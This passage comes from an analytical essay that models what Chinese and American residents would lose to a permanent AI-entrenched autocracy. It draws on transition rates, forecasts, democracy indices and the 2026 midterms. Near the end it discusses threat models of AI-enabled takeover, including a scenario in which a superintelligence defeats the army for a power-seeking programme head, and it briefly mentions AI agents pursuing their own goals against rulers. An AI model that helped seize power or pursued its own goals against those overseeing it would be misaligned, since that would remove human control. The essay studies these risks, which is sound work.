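Russia shows how the party could fall without much gain for residents. Like the Chinese party, the Soviet party took power in a revolution and looked secure seventy years later. After it collapsed in 1991, Russia had some years of competitive politics and then became an autocracy again. Gilley thinks China's conditions are better than the Soviet Union's were, but accepts that a Chinese transition could fail in the same way. Of the new states that emerged from the collapse of communism, Geddes and colleagues count twelve that became democracies at once and nine that became autocracies. Two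 of the twelve were democracies only briefly, and three of the nine democratised later.

A Russian outcome in China would still differ from permanent autocracy, because the new regime could also fall. But the loss formula would count most of the following years as ordinary autocracy, so using the odds of the party's collapse as the odds of democracy would overstate what China stood to lose.

### What forecasters expect

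Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' estimates of the probability of future events. In late 2025, the 41 forecasters on its question *When will The Economist rank China as a democracy* (2021) had a median date of 2085. They gave about a one in four chance that it would happen by 2055, and about the same or a slightly higher chance that it would not happen by 2100. A median sixty years away corresponds to a transition rate of just over 1% a year.

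In 2024, the 24 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government* thought there was a 25% chance of unbroken Communist Party rule until 2100. By September 2025 the estimate had risen to 30%, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will China end COVID zero* (2022). If the party's chance of falling is the same every year, a 30% chance of lasting another 75 years means a 1.6% chance of falling each year.

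Together, the answers imply that democracy arrives at about 70% of the rate at which the party falls, close to the share that Geddes and colleagues found after 1990. The agreement is encouraging but could be luck, because the groups are small and may have been made up of different people.

A third question, Metaculus' *When will China officially cease to be a socialist state?* (2021), has drawn more interest, with 91 forecasters and a median of 2094 in October 2025. China could officially stop calling itself socialist with or without becoming a democracy, so this only loosely supports the other answers. The forecast was also very uncertain in an earlier snapshot, where the middle half of the probability fell between 2051 and 2197.

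Nobody will score these forecasts for decades, so forecasters have little to gain from getting them right. The estimates also include futures in which AI entrenches the party, which the baseline leaves out. If forecasters put a 15% chance on entrenchment before 2085, excluding those futures would raise their 50% chance of democracy by then to 59%, and the yearly rate of democratization from just over 1% to about 1.5%.

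### Freer lives under the same party

Even if China never became a democracy, its people could lose a lot from entrenchment, because life under the Communist Party has varied enormously. The same regime presided over the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the violence of the Cultural Revolution, and the decades of rising incomes and looser control that followed.

In 2007 Rowen cited growing personal liberties, some independence for courts and the media, and village elections. Much of that is now gone. Freedom House describes a civil society devastated by years of repression and a leader with more personal power than any in decades. The reversal is discouraging if one expected steady progress, but it also makes today's China a poor guide to the average year of party rule, since conditions could improve under the next leader.

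A new leader is also the most certain of the possible changes, since Xi is 73. Economic reform began two years after Mao's death without a change of regime, and collective leadership with limited terms came later. Geddes and colleagues found that across all autocracies since 1946, more than half of leadership changes left the regime in place and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. A successor could relax censorship or share power without being a democrat. A ruler could prevent even these changes by leaving an AI system in charge with fixed instructions.

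The next leader could be worse than Xi, so the value of ordinary autocracy in the baseline should be an average over better and worse periods. The model in the previous section used 0.4 for every year of it. If half of those years would have been under a milder autocracy worth 0.5, and the rest stayed at 0.4, the average would be 0.45. The loss from entrenchment in a year without democracy would then rise by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.25.

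Levitsky and Way's account of ageing regimes gives some reason to expect milder periods. If officers become less willing to shoot protesters as the revolution recedes, residents benefit even while the party stays in power. Automated forces would not develop this reluctance.

### A range for the transition rate

Combining the chance that the party falls with the chance that democracy follows gives a yearly transition rate.

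| Evidence | Chance that the party falls, per year | Share of falls that lead to democracy | Transition rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party regimes in general, record since 1990 | 3% | two-thirds | 2% |
| Revolutionary regimes, record since 1990 | 1% | two-thirds | 0.7% |
| Revolutionary regimes, usual mix of forced and peaceful exits | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Metaculus forecasters | 1.6% | about 70% (implied) | just over 1% |

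A defensible range is 0.3% to 2%, with a best guess of about 0.8%. The upper end would fit China if it were an ordinary party regime, but it has lasted more than three times as long as the typical one. The lower end is slightly below every figure in the table because fewer countries are democratising now than in the decades those figures cover. The 1% used for both countries in the model is well inside the range, and the pessimistic 0.2% is just below it. All of these rates describe politics without advanced AI, which could raise or lower them.

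If China has a 0.3% chance of becoming a democracy each year, the chance that it does so at least once in the next century is 26%. At 0.8% a year it is 55%, and at 2% it is 87%. If the three rates are equally plausible, the average chance is 56%.

Entrenchment would make little difference to China's chances of democracy only if the annual transition rate were around 0.1%, or about 10% over a century. For the rate to be that low, the party would have to be several times more secure than other regimes founded by revolution, or democracy would have to follow its fall only about one time in ten.

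## What would the United States have become otherwise?

The status-quo baseline assumes that American democracy would otherwise last indefinitely. This assumption is a large part of why people expect permanent autocracy to harm Americans so much, and until recently few of them would have thought it needed defending. In 2025, however, several organisations that rate democracies recorded a decline in the United States. If that decline leads to ordinary autocracy, Americans would lose much less to a permanent regime than the baseline implies, but if it proves temporary, the estimated loss hardly changes.

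A decline can also stop well short of breakdown. The country could keep free elections while Congress and the courts lost much of their power to check the president. A year of American life would then be worth less than before, but still more than a year under an ordinary autocracy.

### How far American democracy fell in 2025

The Liberal Democracy Index for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, moving the country from 20th to 51st of 179. In a statement released with the data, V-Dem's steering committee described the drop in the score as about three times the second-largest in the world that year. V-Dem has 25,464 yearly scores for countries going back to 1789, and only 36 of them show a larger one-year fall. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

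These scores are estimates, and V-Dem's 68% interval for 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62. The true value has roughly a one-in-three chance of lying outside that interval, but even the top of it is well below 0.75. The largest falls were in limits on the executive, the rule of law, individual liberties and freedom of expression. Nord and colleagues found that legislative constraints on the president lost a third of their value in one year and reached their lowest point in over a century. Freedom of association, the right to vote and the conduct of elections changed little or not at all.

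Elections look stable partly because V-Dem's experts rate them only in election years, so the 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 election. The Electoral Democracy Index, which relies heavily on those ratings, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025. The United States has already lost its status as a liberal democracy, but it would need a further drop more than twice as large to fall below 0.5 and lose its status as an electoral democracy.

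Nord and colleagues put American democracy back at its 1965 level, though they stress that the situation then was fundamentally different. In the early 1960s, much of the South still kept Black citizens from voting. Today nearly all adult citizens can vote, but the limits on the president are weak. The United States has been a full democracy for about sixty years, not two hundred and fifty, which matters when people cite its age as evidence that it will last.

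Other ratings also show a decline. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurement (Schmitz, *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*, September 2026). Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) gives the country 81 points out of 100, down from 93 in 2005. This decline is much slower than the one V-Dem found, and it began two decades ago.

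Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, asks several hundred experts to rate it from 0 to 100. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026) reports that the average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. By July 2026 the average had regained half of that loss, reaching 60 before the next national election. On the same scale, experts recently gave Canada 88, the United Kingdom 83, Poland 63 and Mexico 60.

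### Are the experts too gloomy?

Nearly all of these numbers rest on experts' judgements, and experts may have become harsher over time. Little and Meng started the main dispute about this in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2023). They looked at indicators that need little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade, even though expert ratings had fallen.

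The gap may exist because leaders have switched to subtler methods that simple indicators miss, or because constant news about democratic decline has made experts quicker to see it. As *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* points out, both could be true, though Little and Meng lean towards bias. They concede that they can't rule out a major decline that only judgement can detect. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which maps observable facts onto the experts' scores, also found that the world average had stayed flat or fallen modestly.

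Defenders of expert ratings reply that the answer depends on how democracy is defined, and that election results leave out much of it. A government that harasses journalists and ignores the courts can still lose an election. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, defends Freedom House against the charge of bias. Little and Meng had suggested that many experts live in the United States and hear the same alarming news, but most of Freedom House's analysts are based elsewhere.

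This dispute is mainly about a small drift in the world average over many years. V-Dem's score for the United States fell by 0.18 in a single year, which a gradual change in experts' mood can't explain. Experts may have suddenly marked the country down because they dislike President Donald Trump, but most of them presumably disliked him during his first term too, and Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that their average rating never fell below 60 during that term. They may still be exaggerating, but even if half of V-Dem's recorded fall were bias, the true score for 2025 would be 0.66, and the fall would still be the largest of any country that year.

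The simple indicators that Little and Meng prefer are better suited to another question, which is whether the people in power can still lose.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

*Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding* (Grossman, 2026) reported that Democrats won both the House and the Senate by sizable margins on November 3, 2026, the day before it was published. Turnout was about 49%, according to *The 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy, 2026).

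There had been real doubt about how the election would go. Republican legislators in several states had redrawn congressional districts outside the usual ten-year cycle, and Trump had said he would accept only honest results. In September the political scientist Frances Lee nevertheless published predictions that the election would follow the normal pattern, calling her position "falsifiable optimism". Sides and Lee (2026) reviewed them a week after the vote in *What the midterm showed about American democracy*.

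The president's party lost about as many seats as would be expected from his approval rating. The new district maps didn't protect it and in places increased its losses, because spreading a party's voters across more districts makes each one easier to lose. In North Carolina, Republicans had drawn a map to win 11 of 14 seats, but Democrats looked likely to win 10. Trump accepted the overall result, and losing candidates had so far conceded, though Lee noted that the closest races were still undecided and would be a harder test.

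Lee made her predictions before the vote and they could easily have been wrong, so they are better evidence than explanations that came afterwards. The result also shows that the government had not rigged the electoral system, because it would not then have lost control of Congress. V-Dem's 2025 scores could not show this, since they still relied on the 2024 election.

Voters' confidence also held up. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, found that nearly all voters who backed Democratic candidates, and 81% of those who backed Republican ones, were confident that their own vote was counted accurately. In July, only 25% of Republicans had told Bright Line Watch that American elections were free of pervasive fraud. The questions differ, and people often trust their local count more than the national one, but the July figure shows how much support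 a future claim of a stolen election might find.

Political scientists disagree about what the result means for the next few years. McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, called it a turning point and expected any further attempts to undermine democratic institutions in the next two years to fail. Grossman thought the decline would probably worsen before Trump's term ended, but that Democrats now had real power to resist it.

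The weakness V-Dem recorded was mainly in the limits on the president. An election doesn't restore those limits by itself, but it does give Congress to a party with strong reasons to investigate him. V-Dem's scores describe each country on December 31, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the next release will cover the election but not any oversight that follows. A low score for 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the decline is permanent.

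### Forecasts from before the midterms

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030. The online post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) lists this figure with several others. If the risk is spread evenly over the little more than four years, it is 6–7% a year.

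Forecasters on the same site gave only a 3% chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028. The gap between 25% and 3% suggests that they were mostly imagining a country that falls below some standard of democracy but still changes presidents. That would be a serious loss, but it is very different from a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Quoting the 25% as the chance of dictatorship therefore probably overstates the danger several times.

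The post also lists much higher numbers from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, including 48% for the end of democracy "as we know it". A former top trader on Manifold replied that such questions have vague criteria and that traders have little incentive to correct the prices of long-term bets. If an event is priced at 5% and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%, betting against it locks up 95 cents for perhaps four years to earn five, so few people bother and the price stays too high. Metaculus doesn't require stakes, so its 25% avoids this problem, but the post's author admits that many of the questions have imperfect criteria.

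The U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which Bright Line Watch launched on Metaculus in December 2025, consists of 39 questions about specific events, each asked for 2025–2026 and again for 2027–2028. By August 2026, eleven of the 37 events it was tracking for the first period had happened. For the second period, Metaculus forecasters estimated a 95% chance that at least ten people affiliated with the president would receive pardons or commutations, and a 51% chance that Congress would pass new voting restrictions. Human and AI forecasters estimated a 4% to 11% chance that habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, would be suspended.

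Because the index averages such different events, its level isn't the probability of anything in particular. Changes in it are more informative. The expected level for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a blog post that likes the idea but lists several weaknesses:

- Someone has to choose the questions. One about bribery mentions payments to a cryptocurrency linked to the president, so far a Republican form of corruption, and it is hard to know whether anyone searched as hard for Democratic forms.
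- The index has values for 2021–2024, but they come from applying questions written in 2025 to earlier years. People naturally write questions about what worries them at the time, which makes the past look better.
- A large group of partisans could join the site and push the forecasts up or down.

The first two make comparisons between presidents unreliable. They matter less for the fall from 47% to 39%, since the questions stayed the same.

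Bright Line Watch's experts also estimated what the country will be like in 2032. On average, they gave a 24% chance to free and fair elections with strong checks on power, 41% to free and fair elections with moderate checks, 27% to unfair elections with weak checks, and 8% to leaders whom voters can't remove. The last two add up to a 35% chance that the country will lack free and fair elections.

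That is less alarming when compared with the same experts' view of the country in July 2026. 41% of them already considered its elections unfair and its checks weak, while only 28% thought this the most likely description for 2032. As a group, they expected more recovery than further decline. Their past forecasts have also been too pessimistic, enough that Bright Line Watch now publishes an adjusted version of some of them. Four months after the survey, the governing party lost control of Congress in the elections that many of them considered unfair.

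### How often rich democracies fail

Forecasters' estimates of the risk of democratic breakdown are high compared with the historical record. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in the 1990s that no democracy had fallen since 1950 in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Income per person in the United States is now several times that level. Daniel Treisman later similarly concluded that the risk is very low in countries with both high incomes and long experience of democracy.

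By a rough count, twenty prosperous countries in Western Europe, North America and the Pacific were democracies in 1955. None has become an autocracy since, over a combined total of about 1,400 years. If each country's risk of becoming an autocracy were 0.5% a year, the chance of such a record would be about 0.1%. At 0.2% a year the chance would be about 6%, and at 0.1% about 25%. The record therefore points to a risk of 0.2% a year or less.

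The record of these twenty countries is limited evidence about the United States. They traded with one another and most belonged to the same alliance, so their histories are closer to one case than to twenty independent ones. Few if any of them went through a one-year fall like the American one, so their average may understate the American risk.

The definition of failure matters too. Older studies mostly counted coups and cancelled elections, but leaders now more often keep elections and tilt them. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* separates collapse from decline in the 2010s, when democracy collapsed in Thailand and Venezuela but only declined in Hungary, India and Poland. V-Dem later classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, when its income was well above Argentina's in 1975. If failure includes tilted elections, wealth protects democracies less well than the older record suggests,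 though Hungary was much poorer than the United States and had been a democracy for only about thirty years.

### How often decline reverses

Democratic declines like the American one often end in recovery. V-Dem's researchers call it a "U-turn" when a country becomes less democratic and then recovers. According to the online post on prediction markets, they found that 73% of the episodes of decline since the mid-1990s became U-turns.

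The 73% figure is easy to misread. The post originally had 70% of declines ending in full autocracy, and the corrected version has about 30%. Even the corrected version overstates what the figure shows, because a decline that never reverses can still stop while the country is a democracy. The figure also covers all kinds of countries, including some that were already autocracies when their decline began, and it can't include the outcomes of declines still under way. Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries in decline in 2025, so the eventual rate for the present wave could be quite different.

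U-turns do happen in large countries. Nord and colleagues list one that began in Brazil in 2023. Of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, ten were recovering from an earlier decline. Nord and colleagues also warn that a U-turn can be fragile, and give Zambia as an example.

For the United States, much depends on the 2028 presidential election. Bright Line Watch's experts expect US democracy to be rated 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Trump-endorsed Republican wins. If the Democrat and a Trump-endorsed Republican are equally likely to win, the average is 60.5, almost exactly the July 2026 rating. If the Democrat is twice as likely to win, it is 64. The experts' average forecast therefore reflects a mixture of good and bad outcomes for democracy more than an expectation of a mediocre one.

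Some of the changes would outlast either outcome. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had stopped presidents from removing the leaders of independent agencies, and nine in ten of the experts considered this a threat to democracy. Every future president will have that power unless the Court reverses that decision. But the Court has also ruled against Trump, for example when he tried to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve. About three-quarters of the experts saw that ruling as a benefit.

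Trends in public attitudes are more reassuring. Since 2019, voters in both parties have become less willing to support tactics that are legal but break long-standing norms. The share of Republicans who think it appropriate to use the Justice Department to investigate political opponents fell by more than ten points, although the administration has prosecuted some of its opponents in the meantime. A successor who wanted to go further than Trump might find less voter support than Trump's record suggests.

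I think the decline is more likely to be temporary than permanent. The midterms are the main reason, since declines of this kind usually become permanent when the government stops losing elections. The chance of a worse outcome is still large enough to count in the baseline.

### How the date of the baseline changes the loss

A status-quo baseline depends on the date chosen. At the end of 2025, the democracy index score for the United States was about a quarter lower than in 2023 or 2024, before the decline. If an entrenched regime scores close to zero, measuring from the later date also makes the loss from entrenchment about a quarter smaller.

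In the model, reducing the American loss by a quarter lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 a year. The two countries' total losses were equal on the status-quo baseline, so China's unchanged total becomes a third larger than the American total. If the analyst instead uses Bright Line Watch's ratings for November 2024 and July 2026, the American loss is only about a tenth lower, and China's total, again unchanged, is about a tenth larger than the American total.

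Asking people to rate American democracy in past years would not give a more stable baseline. Democrats rated American democracy at 62 in 2024, but when Bright Line Watch asked them in July 2026 to look back on that year, they gave it 52. They now rate 2017 at 63, up from the 56 they gave it at the time.

The expected-future baseline is less sensitive to one bad year, but it requires a forecast. The table shows the American loss over 50 years for four possible futures without entrenchment, using the model's values, in which a year of today's weakened democracy is worth 0.8.

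| Future without entrenchment | US loss per head over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Democracy as it was before the decline | 40.0 |
| Full recovery after four years | 39.2 |
| Democracy stays at its weakened level | 30.0 |
| Weakened for ten years, then an ordinary autocracy | 14.0 |

A temporary democratic decline in the baseline lowers the loss from permanent AI autocracy by 2%, whereas a slide into ordinary autocracy lowers it by 65%. If someone gives full recovery a 60% chance, permanent weakness 30% and ordinary autocracy 10%, the expected loss is 33.9, about 15% below the loss without any decline. But if the decline is a step towards entrenchment, the loss has to be measured from before the decline began.

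The expected future would also have been a better guide in 2023. Trump had already tried to overturn one election, and a careful forecaster would have given some weight to a second term like the one that followed. The events of 2025 made that future more likely, but it was already possible, so a forecast should have changed less between 2023 and 2025 than the index did.

### A range for the transition rates

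It is more sensible to assume that American democracy has a higher yearly risk of failing over the next five years and a lower one afterwards than to use a single rate throughout. Forecasters saw unusual danger in the few years after 2025, but the history of rich democracies suggests that the risk is very low in normal times. If the 6% or 7% a year implied by Metaculus continued for a century, American democracy would almost certainly fail at least once, which nobody seems to believe.

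For the next five years, 25% now looks like a high estimate, because forecasters made it before the governing party lost Congress and accepted the result. A reasonable low estimate is 3%, the probability they gave to Trump staying in power past 2028. A best guess of 10% allows for a successor who damages elections without abolishing them. After those five years, the record of about 1,400 years without a failure supports a rate of 0.1% to 0.2% a year. A rate of 0.5% allows for the possibility that the present troubles have permanently weakened American democracy.

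Recovery is harder to estimate, because no country like the United States has become an autocracy in modern times. Klimm's figures imply a recovery rate of about 1.2% a year for full autocracies. The 14-year median for all autocratic regimes means that about 5% fall each year, and if a little under half of those are replaced by democracies, the recovery rate is about 2%. The U-turn figure suggests a faster rate, about 8% a year if 73% of failed democracies recovered within 15 years, but most U-turns begin before democracy has failed.

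An American autocracy would probably return to democracy faster than most. It would begin with fifty state governments, a population used to voting, and the kind of competitive elections that Brownlee linked to democracy after an autocracy falls. A range of 1% to 8% seems defensible, with a best guess of 3%.

| | Fragile democracy | Best guess | Secure democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in the next five years | 25% | 10% | 3% |
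| Yearly chance of failure after that | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in a century | 53% | 26% | 12% |
| Constant yearly rate with the same result | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.13% |
| Yearly chance of recovery after a failure | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Expected share of the century spent as a democracy | 72% | 93% | 99% |

Leaving aside what automation might do to politics, the yearly chance that American democracy fails is therefore between about 0.1% and 0.8%, and the yearly chance of recovery is between 1% and 8%. The model's 0.5% for failure is towards the pessimistic end of its range, and its 1% for recovery is the lowest value in its range. On the best guess, an American loses an average of 0.76 a year over the century, compared with 0.8 if democracy were certain to last. In the fragile case the loss is 0.63, so allowing for the possible failure of American democracy lowers the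 estimate by about a fifth at most, unless failure would be much harder to reverse than these rates assume.

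## What if democracy would not have lasted, or another lock-in was coming?

The transition rates estimated so far come from a world in which every government needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They may stop applying once AI can do most of that work. Such rates also change in ordinary times. The political scientist Larry Diamond (2020) split the years 1976–2019 into four eleven-year periods. He put the rate of democratic failure at 14% in 1976–86 (roughly 1.4% a year), under 11% in each of the next two periods (roughly 1% a year), and 18% in 2009–19 (roughly 1.8% a year).

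How much a permanent AI autocracy would change China or the United States depends on what each country would otherwise have become. American democracy might have declined anyway, which would leave Americans with less to lose. Or a rival lock-in, meaning another permanent regime, might have been coming.

### Is democracy a fad?

States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argues that such a short trend is weak evidence about the next thousand years. Democracy in ancient Greece faded after a few centuries, and witch-hunting in Europe took off early in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer.

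How rare democracy looks in the historical record depends on which societies one counts. Many hunter-gatherer bands seem to have made decisions by consensus, so autocracy looks like the exception if one includes them. Democracy has also been the rule among rich industrial countries. It is therefore more useful to know why democracy spread than how rare it used to be.

Garfinkel draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they would lose less by accepting it than by refusing it. Industrialisation reduced what elites stood to lose from democracy. Landowners had much to fear from voters, who could divide up an estate without losing much of its output. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also benefited from the schools that voters wanted. Refusing democracy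 also became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, could disrupt long supply chains and served in mass armies.

Full automation would undo most of this. It would weaken strikes and protests, and educating the public would no longer make elites richer. Many people would depend on welfare payments, which would give them strong reasons to vote for redistribution and give elites strong reasons to stop them from voting. Garfinkel sees the present as a period between industrialisation and automation when conditions for democracy are unusually good.

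Garfinkel put the chance at four in five that the share of people living under a proper democracy will be substantially lower in a thousand years than it is today. The forecast applies only if individual people still exist in some sense, number at least a million and largely govern themselves. Today's share is between 10% and 50%, depending on how strictly one defines democracy. Garfinkel later lowered the estimate to 65%, while admitting that the number was mostly made up.

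Garfinkel's forecast is about the world's population, so it does not mean that American democracy has a 65% chance of failing. But it conflicts with the model. Under the model's common rates, a country is a democracy two-thirds of the time in the long run, well above even the highest estimate of today's democratic share. Anyone who agrees with Garfinkel should use a lower long-run figure for both countries.

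### When governments stop needing people

Democracy could also fade without any elite deciding to end it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve people partly because people vote and partly because states cannot function without them. The second reason is easy to overlook because states have always needed people. AI could reduce that need well beyond the army and police. Tax revenue would come from AI profits instead of wages, and AI systems might draft and apply laws too complex for people to contest. Elections could continue but have less and less effect.

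The closest precedent is the "rentier state", such as a Gulf monarchy that lives on oil income and has little need to tax its residents or listen to them. Autocracies without oil need their people. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped make South Korea and Taiwan democratic, because both had to invest in education and the rule of law. A Chinese government with an automated economy would have less reason to invest in either.

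*Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and finds that automation threatens most of the causes. Many European countries extended the vote around major wars, in effect to compensate people for fighting, and a government with an automated army would not need that bargain. Von Knebel gives this explanation more weight than elites' fear of revolution, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic.

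Once established, democracies also handled information better than centralised regimes. Von Knebel considers this the advantage most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government process the kind of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Von Knebel concedes that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib say they think the rentier comparison is a mistake. They point out that the original theory concerns income from abroad that only a few citizens help to collect. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would still depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production. Even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax or seize it. Norway's government has a great deal of oil money and remains responsive to voters.

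This argument is persuasive as long as leaders have to win elections, but it does not explain what would stop a leader with an automated army from cancelling them. Goldstein and Salib suggest that cheap new weapons could make citizens more dangerous to governments, and that AI agents might have goals of their own and come into conflict with rulers. Both are possible, but relying on either would be unwise. The argument is also weaker for China, where a government that owned the AI and held no competitive elections would look much like a rentier state.

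Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, likewise expects AI to affect democracies and autocracies differently. His data match the earlier studies of rich democracies. None of the 69 democracies that broke down between 1800 and 2007 had an income per person above $10,000. Very rich people mind taxes less, and elections push governments to respond to economic shocks before discontent gets out of hand, so Boix thinks a full democratic crisis in advanced countries is unlikely. Autocracies lack the corrective effect of elections and gain better surveillance from AI, so they may become less likely to democratize.

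Boix's optimism about rich democracies depends partly on how far automation goes. He thought highly skilled workers would most probably stay in demand, but under full automation, all income from production would go to the owners of capital. Wealth may also protect the United States less than his data suggest. Von Knebel cites research finding that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to start but gives no protection once it has begun. V-Dem's scores suggest that decline has begun in the United States.

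### How a shared decline changes the losses

The table applies these views to the model, in which a year of democracy is worth 1, a year of ordinary autocracy 0.4 and a year of entrenched autocracy 0.2. The rates are again invented.

| Effect of AI on politics | US loss per head over 200 years | Chinese loss per head over 200 years | Difference | US loss ÷ Chinese loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (common rates of 1% and 0.5%) | 132.7 | 94.6 | 38.1 | 1.40 |
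| Shared decline: democracies fail at 5% a year, autocracies never democratise | 52.0 | 40.0 | 12.0 | 1.30 |
| Uneven effect: democracies fail at 0.5% a year, autocracies never democratise | 116.0 | 40.0 | 76.0 | 2.90 |

A shared decline lowers the American loss by 81 points and the Chinese loss by 55, which shrinks the difference between them by more than two-thirds. The American baseline falls further because it contained more years of democracy. With an annual failure rate of 5%, an American can expect only about 20 more years of democracy, and after that both countries are ordinary autocracies with the same yearly loss.

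If Boix is right, the difference doubles instead. American democracy mostly survives while China loses its chance of becoming a democracy, so the result is closer to the status-quo baseline. China's total loss is still larger in all three cases, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.1.

These results depend on ordinary autocracy being better than the entrenched kind, but automation could make rulers just as harsh even if their regime could still fall. If a year of ordinary autocracy were worth only 0.2, the same as a year of entrenched autocracy, the Chinese loss under a shared decline would be zero. Americans would lose 16 points each, for their 20 remaining years of democracy. The difference between the countries would still be much smaller than with the common rates, but the American total would now be larger than the Chinese total.

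### The claim that superintelligence ends democracy

The 2026 online essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities, would lead to a de facto global dictatorship whichever country built it. This would be much harder to escape than an ordinary autocracy, which can at least fall. In the essay's scenario, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds an ASI, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army, the ASI defeats it, and Congress can do even less to stop the takeover.

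The essay allows for two ways out. AI might progress slowly, with control of it spread so widely that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. Developers would then have to give it a commitment that nobody could later change, even to fix a mistake in its design.

One critic of the essay replied that dozens of organisations in rival countries are competing to build advanced AI, which looks more like a messy contest than a monopoly. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish stable governments there. Insiders might also leak or sabotage the plan.

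Readers of *By Strong Default* on another forum added that officials would probably take control of such a project before it was finished, and that Oppenheimer did not take over the country after building the atomic bomb. Another reader agreed that automating human labour would destroy democracy but was not convinced that the resulting dictatorship would be global.

Official intervention would change who controlled the superintelligence without making that control any less concentrated. The failures in Iraq and Afghanistan came partly from needing local people's cooperation, and an automated occupation would need less of it. The reply about competition is stronger. Goldstein and Salib make a related point about an earlier argument for AI lock-in. That argument assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic power, but no such institution has ever existed, and elections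 and separated powers make it harder for one to form.

It therefore seems better to treat a rival lock-in as a risk that builds up over time than as the default. But a modest yearly risk still changes the baseline a lot, because preventing one lock-in might only allow another.

### When something else would have done the same damage

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when two causes are each enough to produce it. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. On the counterfactual account of harm, a shot harmed him only if he would have been better off without it. He would have died anyway, so neither gunman seems to have harmed him.

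A rival lock-in is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the example of a young cavalry officer shot dead in a charge. If that bullet had missed, another soldier's bullet would have killed him seconds later. By the counterfactual account, the first bullet deprived him of only a few seconds of life, yet dying so young looks like a terrible misfortune. By the same account, plotters who entrenched themselves in the United States five years before another group would have done so would have deprived Americans of only five years of democracy.

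Derek Parfit suggested assessing the causes together. The two gunmen jointly harm their victim because he would have lived if neither had fired. Neil Feit's version includes only the smallest group of events without which the person would have been better off, so the actions of bystanders don't count.

This works well for the gunmen. It is harder to apply to preemption, because the second lock-in never happens and so cannot be one of the events. But the preparations for it may be real. If a rival group has already recruited supporters and trained an AI system to obey the group, the analyst can remove both plots from the baseline and ask what would have happened.

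One could also accept the small figure but deny that it measures the whole misfortune. The officer was unlucky to be somewhere he would die young whichever bullet hit him. Likewise, a population facing several would-be dictators is badly off even if any one of them makes little difference.

Thieme's question-centred account is the most useful reply for someone choosing what to prevent. If a policy would stop only one plot, the baseline should include the rivals that might follow, but it should leave them out if the policy would stop any group from taking control of an automated army.

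With the common rates and a 1% yearly chance of an equally bad rival lock-in, stopping one entrenchment saves 60 points per American and 36 per Chinese resident over 200 years. Stopping every lock-in saves 133 and 95 points, or about 2.2 and 2.6 times as much. The ratio is higher for China because its gains from reform come later, when a rival lock-in would be more likely to have prevented them.

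### Rival lock-ins in the model

Once a rival lock-in would have arrived, the two futures are equally bad and the loss in every later year is zero. A year therefore counts only if no rival would have arrived by then. With a 1% yearly chance, the probability of that in year t is 0.99^t, so

expected loss per head = sum over all years of 0.99^t × (0.2 + 0.6 × q(t))

where q(t) is still the probability of democracy in year t if nothing has locked in. The factor 0.99^t works just like the 1% discount rate or chance of extinction considered earlier, so the ratio over an unlimited horizon is again 1.55, from an American loss of 68 points and a Chinese loss of 44. If there were separate 1% chances of extinction and of a rival lock-in, the ratio would be 1.93.

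Without these risks, the ratio would approach 1, because the American head start of 40 points would become a tiny share of losses that keep growing. On average, a rival lock-in stops both losses from growing after 100 years. It also cuts the head start to 24 points, but those points are a much larger share of the total.

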